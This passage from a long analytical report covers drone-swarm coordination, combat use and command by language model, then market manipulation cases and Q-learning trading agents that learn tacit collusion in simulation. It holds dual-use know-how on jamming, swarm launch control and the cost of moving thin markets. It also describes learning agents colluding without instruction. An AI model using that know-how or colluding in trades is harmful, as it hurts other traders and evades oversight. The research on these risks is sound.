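2. For B, target 1 now costs 15 + 11 = 26, which still beats 50 and 55. B takes the target from A and raises the price by 25, to 36.
3. For A, target 1 would now cost 46. It takes target 2 at 20 instead and raises that price to 27.
4. C compares 76, 72 and 30, and takes target 3. Every drone now has a target.

The flights add up to 20 + 15 + 30 = 65 seconds, the lowest total of the six possible arrangements. In general, the total can exceed the lowest possible by at most one second per drone, or three seconds here. The drones don't need a central computer for this as long as they all receive one another's bids.

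Now suppose C crashes soon after take-off and target 3 matters most. The quickest way to attack it and one other target is to send B to target 3 and A to target 1, so both remaining drones have to change course. They also have to confirm that C has crashed. If a jammer has only cut its radio link, C will still fly to target 3, and B will arrive there too. The software can wait longer before treating a silent drone as lost, but then a target may escape.

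### Why larger groups are harder to connect

A group of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, because each drone can link to *n* − 1 others and each link is shared by two drones. Three drones have 3 possible links, eight have 28, 25 have 300 and 100 have 4,950.

The formula overstates the problem when all the drones are close together, because one broadcast can reach every drone in range. Suppose each drone sends its position and current target ten times a second, in a 100-byte message. If every drone can hear all the others, 25 drones need 0.2 megabits per second and 100 drones need 0.8, which is easily manageable. If the drones are so spread out that each has to repeat every message once, 25 drones need 5 megabits per second and 100 drones need 80. Four times as many drones then produce sixteen times the traffic, not counting any video.

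Swarmer's drones at first overloaded their networks by sending one another too much information, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. One remedy is to send less, and another is to split the drones into groups. Connecting each of 100 drones to every other takes 4,950 links, but only 495 are needed if the drones form ten groups of ten and one drone in each group keeps in touch with the other groups. If that drone crashes, its group loses contact with the others until another drone takes over.

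Jamming also limits a fleet's size. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer ten times as far from a drone as its neighbour is needs a hundred times the neighbour's power to match its signal. A tight group is therefore fairly hard to jam, but a group searching a wide area has to spread out, and its links may be longest when it is nearest the enemy's jammers. If jamming cuts the group in two, both halves may send drones to the same target.

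These problems help explain why some Ukrainian analysts thought in early 2026 that mature swarms of even tens of drones were still two or three years away. The Straits Times attributes this largely to the difficulty of scaling mesh networks.

### What armies have used

The best-documented swarms in combat are small. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces part of a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times. He typically flew three drones and said others had flown up to eight. Many articles cite a figure of 25 drones, which comes from Kupriienko and refers to tests.

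In a common mission, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. An operator gives them an area to search and the command to engage once they spot an enemy position. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the software determines which one drops its bombs and when. The software can also set the order of attack and adapt when a battery runs low, according to the company's account in Cherevko's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). On the independence scale, this counts as choosing the means to a given goal, though the choice is fairly narrow with only two bombers. The evidence grade for groups of three to eight drones is "used".

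Swarmer's own figures are much larger. Its filing to sell shares in the United States mentions data from more than 100,000 combat missions, according to razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*. That total carries some weight because a company can get into legal trouble for false statements in such a filing. But it doesn't show how many drones flew on each mission, and it may include flights by a single drone. Kupriienko has also said that one swarm can include up to 690 drones, split into groups. Yet according to the same article by Kryzhanivska, the company had spent the previous six to seven months bringing its software into operational use on small drones, starting with groups of ten or more. The figure of 690 is probably what the software is designed to handle.

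Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves more to the operator. One operator controls several drones, which find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. Operators have used it in combat to hit targets in quick succession, according to *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Straits Times that it had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop. Its grade is also "used" because of this combat use, although the praise comes from one user.

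In Gaza in 2021, Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm to find Hamas groups that were firing rockets. The case is good evidence that Israel flew several drones together, but because it is unclear how the drones communicated, it is only weak evidence that they divided the work themselves.

Russia's V2U, the strike drone that reportedly picks its own targets, may coordinate by sight. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in the order of attack. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over its target. Radio jamming can't block these visual cues, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the order by mistake, and the drones behind it may follow.

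Much of the public evidence that Russia's V2U drones coordinate with one another comes from one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who is now an adviser to the defence minister. He reported that seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, then dived towards parked vehicles and people at a market. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports his view that the drones' colours helped them recognise one another, and notes that Ukrainian military intelligence did not address whether they work as a swarm. Calibre Defence's account of the same report mentions colourful markings on only one of the seven. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also lists coordination by visual markings among the V2U's observed behaviour.

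The group flights deserve a grade of "used", but the exact rules behind the colours are less certain. According to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*, Russia has since fitted the V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, which suggests that paint alone was not enough to coordinate the drones.

The attack on the market also shows that coordination can multiply a mistake, because a well-coordinated group sent to the wrong place will bring seven drones there. Kupriienko accepts that software errors are possible, and says that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong but cannot do so with a swarm. In his view, whoever assigns the search area remains responsible for making sure no civilians are in it.

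### Demonstrations and the numbers attached to them

Outside combat, the gap between what developers claim and what they have flown is just as wide.

| System | Claimed capacity | Largest group reported in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine | 690 | 25 |
| Nemyx, United States | Hundreds | At least 20 |
| Saab's system, Sweden | 100 per soldier | 10, in a video |
| British test bed | No limit | 8 |
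| Atlas, China | 96 per command vehicle | No independent count |

In the January 2026 live-fire test in Florida, one operator used Auterion's Nemyx software to send three drones against three targets, according to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The head of the company told The Straits Times that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. He also claims that Nemyx can support hundreds of drones in a swarm, as Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*.

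The Swedish figure comes from the defence minister, Pål Jonson, quoted in Jennings's *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*. The demonstration video from the same month shows ten quadcopters over snowy forests, according to Gosselin-Malo's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025).

The British trial is better documented than most because journalists watched it. On 28 April 2026, eight quadcopters flew near Usk in Wales for the Ministry of Defence. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column, and the group carried out a simulated bombing after a person approved it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). But Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that each drone had a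 human safety pilot on standby. The trial therefore needed at least as many people as drones. The company called this a safety requirement for the day. Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, says the Army has since completed eight weeks of experiments with an eight-drone test bed. This evidence supports a grade of "tested" for a swarm of eight.

About a hundred drones could already fly together a decade ago. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and late the next year American fighters released about 100 small Perdix drones in flight, according to RUSI's commentary. The Pentagon put the exact number at 103 when it announced the test in January 2017. The usual combat group in Ukraine still had only three drones in 2025. The tests were easier than combat, because there were no enemy jammers along the route and the Perdix drones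 had no bombs to deliver.

China's two best-known claims both come from its state broadcaster, CCTV. The first, that a single soldier can control more than 200 drones, comes from a programme about tests at a military university. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* relays the claim from the South China Morning Post. The programme's footage showed researchers monitoring several drones on a screen. The second claim concerns Atlas, a system with 48 drones per launch vehicle and up to 96 per command vehicle. CCTV's film shows Atlas drones picking out a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and hitting it, but SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that nobody has independently verified this. Both claims merit a rating of "tested" at most, with doubt about the numbers.

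An operator also has less control over each drone as the number of drones rises, so a high ratio of drones to operators mostly measures how much the operator has delegated. Looking at each of 200 drones for five seconds would take nearly 17 minutes. An operator with that many drones can set tasks and watch for alarms, but can't check what each one is about to hit.

### Turning spoken orders into drone tasks

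Operators usually give tasks to a group of drones through a screen. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million prize contest for software that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for many kinds of machine (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The planned role for language models is to help translate these orders, which is a smaller role than commanding the swarm.

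One successful entry divides the work among several companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). A freely available OpenAI model translates the spoken order into digital instructions, and software from Noda AI controls the drones. People familiar with the plan said OpenAI's model would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Several defence officials also wanted generative AI limited to translating commands, according to The Decoder.

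Suppose an officer says, "Watch the bridge until dawn and report any armour, but stay north of the village." The language model might turn this into a list with the place, the end time, the type of object to report and the forbidden area. Ordinary software can check that the bridge exists and that the drones have enough battery. An auction like the one above can then pick the drones, and each drone's own software does the flying. The language model finishes before the first drone takes off, so it never has to generate text in the short time available to avoid a collision.

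Limiting the model to translation is sensible, but the model can still affect targeting. If it drops "north of the village" from a strike order, the drones may search the village, and every later program will carry out the faulty task as written. A missing restriction is harder for software to detect than an impossible coordinate, because the shorter order is also valid. Showing the officer the finished task on a map before launch would catch many such errors, but it would delay the launch somewhat, and a tired officer may approve the task without looking closely.

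By November 2026 the Pentagon was testing the entries live and eliminating companies each round. It plans to publish the results once the contest ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Until then, there is no public data from the contest on how often the software misunderstands an order, or whether it copes with gunfire in the background, two officers speaking at once, or an order that changes mid-mission. Turning spoken orders into drone tasks therefore gets a weak "tested". The idea that a language model could command a fleet through a battle, choosing targets and changing plans as the enemy reacts, is only "argued".

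Anthropic submitted a proposal to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google also entered and passed the first selection, but withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

### Launching, charging, arming and repairing

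Swarmer's software reduces the crew for a typical strike from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and a pilot), according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*. That is a big reduction for an army short of soldiers, but a mission with three drones still needs one person per drone.

That count leaves out the people who support the operators. RUSI's commentary lists drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly supporting each Ukrainian operator. In FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, a Norwegian officer calls it a "myth" that unmanned systems need few people, though he expects swarms to reduce the number.

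Batteries alone create a lot of work. A small reconnaissance drone can watch from its post for 30 to 40 minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. If each flight lasts 30 minutes, keeping ten drones in the air requires a landing every three minutes, or 480 a day. Saab's drones can fly back to base by themselves when their batteries run low, according to heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*. That saves the pilot time, but someone or something still has to recharge the drone, clean its camera and replace any cracked propellers.

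Attack drones that explode on their targets don't need recharging, but someone has to replace each one and fit the new drone with an explosive charge. If arming a drone takes five minutes, one person needs more than eight hours to prepare 100 of them, while the software can launch them all in seconds.

Armies can load drones into launchers before an attack. Each Atlas launch vehicle reportedly carries 48 drones, and the Spiderweb drones were already in their trucks when the attack began. A launcher like this needs few people at the moment of attack, so software that gained control of it could in principle launch every drone on board. People would then have to reload the launcher before the software could use it again.

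## How trading algorithms and false news have moved markets

Exchanges' computers accept orders from other computers, so a program with an account and some money can trade within a fraction of a second, without anyone doing physical work. It can distort a price by placing orders that move it directly, or by spreading false information that leads other people to place orders that move it.

### How an order book sets a price

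An order book is an exchange's list of buy and sell offers that nobody has accepted yet. This invented example is for one company's shares.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | 500 |
| $10.02 | | 300 |
| $10.01 | | 200 |
| $10.00 | 200 | |
| $9.99 | 400 | |
| $9.98 | 300 | |

Someone who wants 600 shares immediately has to buy 200 at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.03. The lowest asking price is now two cents higher, although nothing about the company has changed. In a thin market, where few shares are for sale at each price, the same order would move the price further.

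Real order books work much like this. One of the busiest is for the E-mini, a contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the earliest. Anyone can see how many contracts are waiting up to ten price steps from the last trade, but not who placed the orders. Traders use the book to judge supply and demand, but they can't tell whether the sell orders come from fifty people or from one person who is only pretending to want to sell.

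Some trading algorithms split a large order into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Market-making programs offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between the two prices. Arbitrage programs trade on the difference between two prices that ought to match, and others trade on the words in a headline. Many of these programs follow fixed rules.

### What it costs to move a price

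Researchers have found in many markets that the effect of an order grows roughly with the square root of its size:

impact = Y × volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Volatility here is the size of a typical day's price move, and Y is a number, usually close to 1, that researchers fit to past trades. If Y is 1 and volatility is 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the daily volume moves the price by 2 percent × √0.01, or 0.2 percent. Moving the price by 10 percent would take an order for 25 days' volume, since 2 percent × √25 is 10 percent. For a share with $4 billion of trading a day, that is $100 billion.

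Thin markets are far cheaper to move, because they have less volume and usually more volatility. If a small company's shares trade $1 million a day with 5 percent volatility, a 10 percent move takes four days' volume, or $4 million. For an obscure cryptocurrency with $100,000 of daily trading and 20 percent volatility, the same move takes $25,000.

The rule is an average drawn mostly from orders that traders spread out to avoid disturbing the price. It becomes unreliable when an order is a large part of the day's volume, when someone forces it through in minutes, or when other traders leave the market. The figure of 25 days' volume is well outside the range where the rule is reliable, so it supports only the conclusion that ordinary buying could hardly produce such a move in a large market.

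The rule also leaves out the effect of selling. A manipulator who pushes a price up by buying has to sell later, which pushes the price back down. Manipulators therefore look for ways to move a price without paying for it, or for a second market where they can earn more from the move than they spent causing it.

### Spoofing and the question of intent

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't real. In the order book above, a spoofer who wants to buy cheaply might offer 5,000 shares at $10.03. Other traders expect heavy selling and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys from them and cancels the fake offer.

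Investigators can't identify spoofing from a single cancelled order, because honest market makers also cancel orders constantly, when the price has moved or they have traded enough elsewhere. Most laws therefore depend on what the trader meant to do. American law has expressly banned spoofing since the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, and defines it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Investigators usually have to infer that intent from trading patterns, messages or the design of the software.

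The design of Navinder Singh Sarao's trading programs showed that he placed sell orders he did not want filled. Sarao traded E-minis from London, partly from his home in Hounslow, and pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes two programs. The main one placed a block of sell orders a little above the market price and moved the whole block whenever the price moved, usually within half a second, so that buyers never reached it. The other kept his orders at the back of the queue, so that other orders would be filled first.

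Sarao turned the programs on and off with his mouse, and he also spoofed by hand, with orders of the largest size the exchange allowed. He made about $12.9 million in just over five years, about 85 percent of it with the two programs. But he could deceive other traders almost as well by hand. The large orders he placed himself earned about $2,350 each, while the main program earned about $2,600 each time he activated it. Automation apparently helped him mainly by keeping fake orders in the market for long periods without anyone accepting them.

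The evidence grade for spoofing with software is "confirmed" because Sarao pleaded guilty. The independence grade is "executes a given plan" because he decided what to trade and when to start and stop.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion. Preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, show the S&P 500 down 4.35 percent at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58 percent minutes later.

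The official account, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, begins at 2:32, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, "without regard to price or time". The weakness of this rule is that high volume doesn't always mean many buyers. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

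By 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds. In more than 300 of them, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

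With Y = 1, the square-root rule predicts that selling 75,000 contracts would have moved the price by only about 0.27 percent, given the volume and volatility of the preceding days. Those figures, about 2.4 million contracts and 1.54 percent on the researchers' own measure of volatility, come from a presentation of the same study, also called *The Flash Crash*. Using the much higher volume and volatility of 6 May itself gives only about 1.2 percent. The rule assumes that other traders stay in the market, but too few did that afternoon.

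People still dispute what caused the crash. American authorities said that Sarao's orders helped start it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He activated his main program about 14 times that day, and while it ran, his fake orders averaged over 20 percent of the sell side. But he activated it more than 3,600 times over the years, including on each of the two days before the crash, so the program was not enough to cause a crash by itself. Critics also rejected the regulators' emphasis on the mutual fund, and the CME contested it, according to Fortune (2016).

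Fast trading firms were also suspected of causing the crash. In a 2014 draft of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause it but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the published version, they reported that the firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. Short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The best explanation is probably a combination of a nervous market, a large sale under a bad rule, and many programs reacting to one another. This could happen without intelligent software or anyone intending a crash.

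Sarao received a year of home detention in 2020, after four months in a London jail, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest firms in American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a botched software update. The SEC later found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function kept sending orders because the part of the system that should have stopped it no longer did.

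In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same error on those servers.

This malfunction is a confirmed case of software moving many prices without anyone intending it to. The program bought high and sold low until people managed to shut it down, and Knight was the main victim. The program had no goal, so the malfunction isn't evidence of software pursuing one against its owner's wishes.

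### India's case against Jane Street

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the American trading firm Jane Street in July 2025 of pushing a small market to profit in a much larger one. The larger market was in options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. An option lets its buyer profit from a price move for a small payment up front. A put gains value when the index falls, and a call when it rises. SEBI's order, which the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces, includes a detailed account of 17 January 2024, a day on which Bank Nifty options expired. At the exchange rate Fortune (2025) used for the case, the sums were roughly these:

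1. From 9:15 to 11:47, while the market was falling, Jane Street bought about $515 million of bank shares and futures (contracts to trade the shares later at a set price). This supported the index, which made puts cheaper and calls dearer.
2. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls, building a bet on a falling index worth about $3.8 billion, more than seven times its purchases.
3. From 11:49 to the close, it sold nearly all the shares and futures. The index fell, and the firm made about $87 million on its options that day.

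The scheme, if it was one, depended on the options market being much larger than the share market. Options turnover that day, adjusted for how strongly each option follows the index, was 353 times turnover in the shares. Jane Street's purchases came to about 6 percent of the day's trading in the bank shares and their futures. Under the square-root rule, with 2 percent volatility, purchases of that size would have raised prices by about half a percent. On $3.8 billion, that could be worth about $19 million. The firm's losses on shares and futures averaged about $1.6 million a day across the 15 days on which SEBI found this pattern.

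SEBI inferred intent from the repetition and from those losses, since it saw no other sensible reason to buy so heavily and then sell everything within hours. It wrote that the firm's trading systems were "clearly designed to reverse" the morning purchases. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) describes the case as algorithmic manipulation, but SEBI's argument rests on the size and timing of the trades and would apply equally well if people had placed them manually.

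Part of SEBI's evidence that Jane Street pushed prices up is weaker than it looks. SEBI added together the differences in price between each of the firm's trades and the trade before. For ICICI Bank the total was 1,653 rupees, on a share that cost about 1,000 rupees and fell by 6 rupees during the period. The total is so large because a share's price keeps moving between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, and a buyer who keeps paying the higher one adds a small amount each time. The total shows that the firm bought aggressively, but not how much lower the index would have been without its buying.

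Jane Street denies manipulation and says the trades were arbitrage between the options and the shares. That might explain why it bought one and bet against the other, but ordinary arbitrage keeps the two sides roughly equal, and here one was seven times the size of the other. The firm also points to two reviews in 2024, by the exchange and by SEBI's own surveillance department, that found no proof of manipulation, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*.

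SEBI counted 21 suspicious days and ordered the seizure of about $570 million. It lifted a temporary trading ban once Jane Street had deposited the money in escrow. On 21 October 2026 an appeals tribunal reserved its decision on whether SEBI must hand over more records, and SEBI said the matter was still under investigation, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. No ruling had been reported by early December. The trades are well documented, but the claim that they were manipulation should stay at "used" until someone independent has tested it. If SEBI is right, the software was again carrying out a plan it had been given.

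### False news

False news can move a market without the person spreading it having to pay for any trades. On 23 April 2013, people hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and wrote a post claiming that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about 1 percent, or some $136 billion, within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the report. Programs that trade on headlines probably sold first, and other programs may have followed the falling price, but no public record shows how much of the selling was automatic.

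On 22 May 2023, an image, probably AI-generated, that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, partly through accounts with paid verification badges, one of which posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The timing suggests that the image caused the dip, but the index often moves that much for no obvious reason.

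A one-line false message from a trusted news agency's real account moved the market about three times as far as an AI-generated picture. The source seems to have mattered more than the quality of the fake. Generative AI makes convincing pictures and articles much cheaper to produce, but it doesn't by itself provide an account that traders already trust.

On 7 April 2025, a false story again moved share prices without the use of AI. Prices were falling steeply over new American tariffs when reports spread that the White House was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 jumped by several percent within minutes, then fell back when the White House called the reports false. They seem to have begun with a misreading of a television interview. Two days later, Donald Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries.

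No case from 2025 or 2026 shows as clearly that generated content or an AI agent moved a major market. The closest example of an AI agent moving a price is from late 2024, in a market that barely existed beforehand. Truth Terminal, an X account that posted text from a language model, promoted a new cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose total value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks. An anonymous person had created the coin, and human speculators supplied the money and much of the publicity. A chatbot can evidently help inflate a tiny market, but this case is little evidence that one could do the same to shares in a large bank.

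### What stands in a manipulator's way

Circuit breakers pause trading after a large price move. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands, which regulators introduced after the flash crash. A pause gives people time to find a faulty program or deny a false report. Circuit breakers do little against a spoofer who moves a price by a fraction of a percent thousands of times, because no single move is large enough to trigger a pause.

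Position limits cap how much of a contract one trader may hold, which reduces the profit from pushing a price. Traders can get around the limits by using several companies or accounts, so regulators have to work out which ones belong to the same group. SEBI treated four Jane Street companies as one group, and noted that the Indian company could buy and sell shares within the same day, which the rules barred the group's foreign companies from doing.

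Brokers' computers check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject any that are too large, too far from the current price or beyond the customer's credit. American rules require such checks, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 after the SEC found its controls inadequate. The checks would constrain an AI agent as much as a person, since both need a broker or direct access to an exchange. Exchanges add their own checks. CME Group (2010) said its credit controls, order size limits and price bands all worked as designed during the flash crash. That may be true, but the price still collapsed, because many orders that are acceptable individually can do harm together.

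Surveillance looks for suspicious patterns after the trades have happened, and it can be slow. Sarao spoofed from 2009 to 2014. SEBI began examining Jane Street in April 2024 only because newspapers had covered a lawsuit in which the firm accused former employees of stealing a secret Indian trading strategy. In February 2025 the exchange told the firm to stop certain trading patterns, and SEBI says the firm was still using them in May. When false news moves a market, surveillance can only look for people who placed suspicious bets beforehand, so it misses a liar who didn't trade.

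Still, investigators who follow the trades eventually reach an account and its owner. In these cases, the people behind the accounts wanted to sell a fund's contracts, fill customers' orders or profit from a price they had distorted, and their software either carried out the plan or broke down. The cases therefore confirm the weak form of the market claim. They do not support the strong form, in which a program manipulates markets for a purpose of its own, and they leave open whether programs that learn by trading could come to collude or cheat without anyone telling them to.

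## Whether learning trading agents collude or manipulate on their own

People wrote the rules for Sarao's programs and for the one that sold 75,000 contracts in the flash crash, whereas a program trained by reinforcement learning learns its own. Economists worry most about tacit collusion, in which competitors keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

### Why two traders gain by holding back

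Suppose a share costs $100, and two traders have each worked out that it will be worth $112 by the end of the day. Every 1,000 shares that either trader buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the price reached after all their purchases. The table shows one trader's profit in thousands of dollars.

| | Rival buys 3 blocks | Rival buys 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 3 blocks | 18 | 15 |
| Trader buys 4 blocks | 20 | 16 |

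Buying 4 blocks pays better whatever the rival does, so two competing traders each buy 4 and make $16,000. If both bought 3, they would make $18,000 each. Human traders could agree to buy 3, although the agreement would probably be illegal and each would be tempted to break it.

Retaliation can keep both traders at 3 blocks without an agreement. A trader who buys 4 blocks while the other buys 3 gains an extra $2,000 that day. If the other responds by buying 4 as well, each makes $2,000 a day less than when both bought 3. Two days of retaliation therefore turn the extra purchase into a net loss.

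### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a score for every combination of situation and action. Each score estimates the profit from taking that action in that situation, including the profits that follow later. After each trade, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

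α is the weight given to the latest experience, and ρ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later profits count for less. The program usually picks the action with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to test how much it earns. It does this less often as training goes on.

For example, take α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, and suppose the program's only input is whether the price rose moderately or sharply the day before. After a moderate rise, its table gives 340 for buying 3 blocks and 320 for buying 4. After a sharp rise, its highest score is 300. Yesterday the price rose moderately, and today the program happens to try 4 blocks while its rival buys 3. It makes 20, the highest profit available, but the price rises sharply. The latest experience is therefore worth 20 + 0.95 × 300 = 305, and the score for buying 4 blocks after a moderate rise drops to 0.9 × 320 + 0.1 × 305 = 318.5.

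The score falls because the trade led to a situation where the program had earned less in the past. If it had bought 3 blocks, the same calculation would have raised that score from 340 to 340.1. After enough repetitions, a program can settle on holding back, even though nothing in its table refers to a rival.

### The simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether this happens when two Q-learning programs trade in the same simulated market. The market ran in periods, each with a new asset:

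1. Both programs receive the asset's exact value and place their orders.
2. A random order arrives, standing in for "noise traders", who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
3. A market maker sees only the combined total of these orders and sets a price, using past data to estimate what the asset is worth.
4. Another group of investors buys more the further the price is below its usual level, and sells when the price is above it. The paper calls them information-insensitive, because they respond only to the price.
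5. The asset pays out, and each program updates one score.

Each program chooses among 15 order sizes and remembers only the last period's price and value, but its table still needs 46,500 scores. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the experiment.

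They measured collusion by comparing the programs' profits with two benchmarks:

excess profit = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A result of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the programs earn as much as a perfect cartel. With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the average was about 0.75. The programs' profits were still only about 10 percent above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel earns only slightly more than competitors do. In the share example, a perfect cartel of two makes 12.5 percent more than two competitors ($18,000 against $16,000), and three-quarters of that is a little over 9 percent.

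The trading programs never set a price and could not communicate. Each traded somewhat less on the information it had. Fortune's report that the finding showed AI could "pervasively form price-fixing cartels" is therefore misleading.

### Retaliation in calm markets

With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs seemed to avoid aggressive trading because it set off retaliation. After training, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price with an unexpected order. When the order was 0.25 percent of a program's usual trade, the programs did not react on average. When it was 2.5, 11.5 or 15 percent, both traded aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount regardless of the order's size, and reacted more weakly in the period after that.

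The researchers also forced one program to trade aggressively for a single period. It made more money in that period, but then both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In another test, the researchers removed the previous period's price from the programs' memory, and excess profit fell to zero. This is the best evidence that the programs used the price to respond to each other.

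They learned this in stages. Early in training, when both programs traded mostly at random, aggressive orders earned the most. Both programs then began trading aggressively, and the score for aggressive trading fell. Cautious trading eventually scored higher after a moderate price move. Since cautious trading produces another moderate move, the pattern continued. After a large move, aggressive trading still scored best, which had the effect of a punishment.

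It is less certain whether the programs' apparent retaliation really works as a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, audited Q-learning programs that set prices for competing products. In 914 of 1,024 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices after any disturbance. Forcing one program to raise its price, which helps its rival, set off the same apparent retaliation as a price cut. The study consistently found high prices, but it did not reliably support the idea that the threat of punishment sustained them. The main tests by Dou and colleagues only push the price in the direction that hurts the programs, so an obvious check would be to push it the other way.

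### Shared errors in noisy markets

When random orders dominate the price, the programs still make excess profits, but for a less sophisticated reason. Suppose noise traders in the share example either buy or sell 5 blocks each day, at random. A trader who buys 4 blocks while the rival buys 3 makes either nothing or $40,000. A trader who buys 3, like the rival, makes either $3,000 or $33,000. The averages are still $20,000 and $18,000, but the larger order's results vary more.

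If a program tries 4 blocks on several unlucky days, its score for that order drops and it stops choosing the order, so it never collects the results that would correct the score. After several lucky days the score is too high, but the program keeps choosing the order and later results bring the score down. Errors from bad luck therefore last longer than errors from good luck. This affects aggressive orders most because their results vary most.

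Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". If only one program wrongly avoided large orders, it would lose money to a rival that traded more aggressively, but when both make the same error, both earn more. In this market, when the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, the other did not react.

| Simulated market | What keeps the programs cautious | Who loses money to them |
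|---|---|---|
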